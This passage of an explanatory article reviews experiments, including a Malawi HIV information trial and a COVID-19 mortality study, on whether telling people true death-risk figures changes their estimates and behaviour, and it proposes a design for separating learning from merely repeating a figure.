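| Person of the same age and sex with HIV | About a year | +4.1 | 1.3 |
| The respondent | About two weeks | +1.6 | 1.3 |
| The respondent | About a year | +0.4 | 1.4 |

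People told the true figure became more optimistic about others than the control group did, but there is no clear evidence that they became more optimistic about themselves. After a year, the effect on their estimates of their own chance of dying could plausibly be between about −2 and +3 points. The trial's public registration, *The Benefits of Knowledge* in the AEA RCT Registry, lists these estimates among the main outcomes, so this test was planned.

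The videos had about the same effect however wrong people's estimates had been, so people don't seem to have learned the exact figures. If they had, those whose estimates were furthest below the life table should have raised them most. Ciancio and colleagues conclude that the general message of the videos mattered more than the numbers.

The information still changed behaviour. A year later, an estimated 6.4 percent of the treated group had several sexual partners and did not use condoms, compared with 7.6 percent of the control group. The treated group was also more likely to abstain from sex (36.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent). People may misreport their sex lives, but younger women in the treated villages also had fewer recent pregnancies and births, which fits the reported changes.

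Greater confidence in their own survival can hardly explain this, since participants' estimates of it barely changed. The researchers think people realised that those with HIV were living longer, so more potential partners would have the virus. Participants given the information put the chance of catching HIV from having several partners about 5 points higher than the control group did. Most had probably overestimated that chance already, so information meant to correct exaggerated estimates of the risk of dying seems to have made them overestimate the risk of infection even more.

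Some effects may have lasted for years. Purcell, Kohler and colleagues (2024) found in *Mortality Risk Information and Health Seeking Behavior During an Epidemic* that people who had received the information were more likely to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They collected the vaccination data in 2021 and 2022, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

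### Learning a figure or repeating it

A person who reads that the death rate is 0.2 percent and is then asked for it can repeat the figure. They may also start from it and adjust upward, as Armantier's students seem to have done with their own earlier answers. In both cases the estimate becomes more accurate without the person having learned much. Akesson and colleagues decided not to pay for accuracy because participants could have earned the money by copying the number they had just seen.

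Asking people again weeks or months later is a better test of learning than asking immediately, because they are less likely to still have the number in mind. A year later in Malawi, people who had been given the information still made different estimates for others than the control group did, which is good evidence of learning. But the researchers did not measure these estimates immediately after giving the information, so it is unclear how much the effect had faded. If an effect disappears, people may have only repeated the figure at first, or they may have learned it and then forgotten it.

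A delayed test also needs a control group, because other events can change people's estimates in the meantime. Across the whole Malawian sample, the average survival estimate for a healthy person fell from 70.0 percent in 2017 to 65.4 percent a year later. The average probably fell by 2 or 3 percentage points in the group given the information and by about 7 in the control group. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that the information made people more pessimistic.

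Researchers can also ask people about a risk they haven't been told. Someone who has understood a one-year risk of death should be able to give a sensible answer for five years, while someone who is repeating a number may give the same answer for both. Researchers can also show some people the same number in an unrelated sentence, such as one about the share of Americans with a rare surname. If those people's estimates of their chance of dying fall too, the number is having an effect regardless of what it refers to.

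### Why a true figure may change little

People may accept a statistic but think it does not apply to them. This fits the results in Malawi, where some participants said they were strong and took good care of themselves, or that they were old and weak. Ciancio and colleagues also mention religious belief, since 90 percent strongly agreed that events in their lives followed a divine or greater plan. But the information also had no clear effect on estimates for "someone like you", which the survey defined as a person of the same age and sex in the community. Perhaps people answered that question with themselves in mind.

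This explanation fits Abel and colleagues' experiment less well, because participants estimated the death rate of a whole age group. Knowing about their own health gives people no reason to estimate the rate for everyone under 40 at 2 percent after reading that it is 0.2 percent. Only 7.8 percent of participants said the information was irrelevant to someone with their health and place of residence.

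Distrust of the source could explain why people reject a figure for others as well as for themselves, but it would have to be much more common than people reported to explain most of the remaining error. Only 6.8 percent of Abel and colleagues' participants said the information was not credible, and in Malawi 79 percent said it correctly described what happened in their community. Some people may have been too polite to express doubt to the researchers who had given them the figures.

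People's original estimates may also not have reflected considered beliefs. Abel and colleagues asked people who had already given estimates whether the true figures were higher than they had thought, lower or about the same. Forty-three percent said about the same, although this group's average estimates for people under 50 were around ten times too high. The researchers suggest that many people regard both 0.2 and 2 percent as "low". If so, the true figure gave them no reason to change their minds.

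Among people who had seen only the rate for their own age and said it was higher than they had thought, 72 percent had actually overestimated it. People who said the risk was higher than expected also showed the largest increases in donations and interest in the videos. Their behaviour was more closely related to their impression of the figure than to the difference between the figure and their estimate. But the researchers did not assign these impressions at random, so people who were already worried may have been more likely both to call the risk high and to donate.

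Part of the difficulty may be that a small percentage means little without something to compare it to. Freeman and colleagues recommend showing people their risk from COVID-19 alongside the risks of several imaginary people, described by age and health. But they found that differences in presentation generally had small effects, so better presentation alone is unlikely to correct large errors.

The three explanations predict different results:

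| Reason for a weak effect | Estimates for others of the same age | Estimates for oneself | What should increase the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average seems not to apply | Move toward the figure | Hardly change | A figure based on the person's own health |
| The source seems unreliable | Hardly change | Hardly change | A source the person trusts |
| The number expressed no considered belief | Vary with the question format | Vary with the question format | A question that is easier to answer |

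One experiment could randomly vary the figure's source, the response format and whether the figure takes the person's health into account, to test how each affects people's estimates. Participants would estimate the risk of dying from the disease for themselves and for others their age, and compare it with the risk of dying from a year of driving. They would answer before seeing the figure, immediately afterwards and again a month later. The last survey should ask what figure they had been shown, to distinguish people who rejected it from those who forgot it. The sample would need enough young and old people to analyse the two groups separately, since a correct figure should lower most young people's estimates of their risk and may raise older people's.
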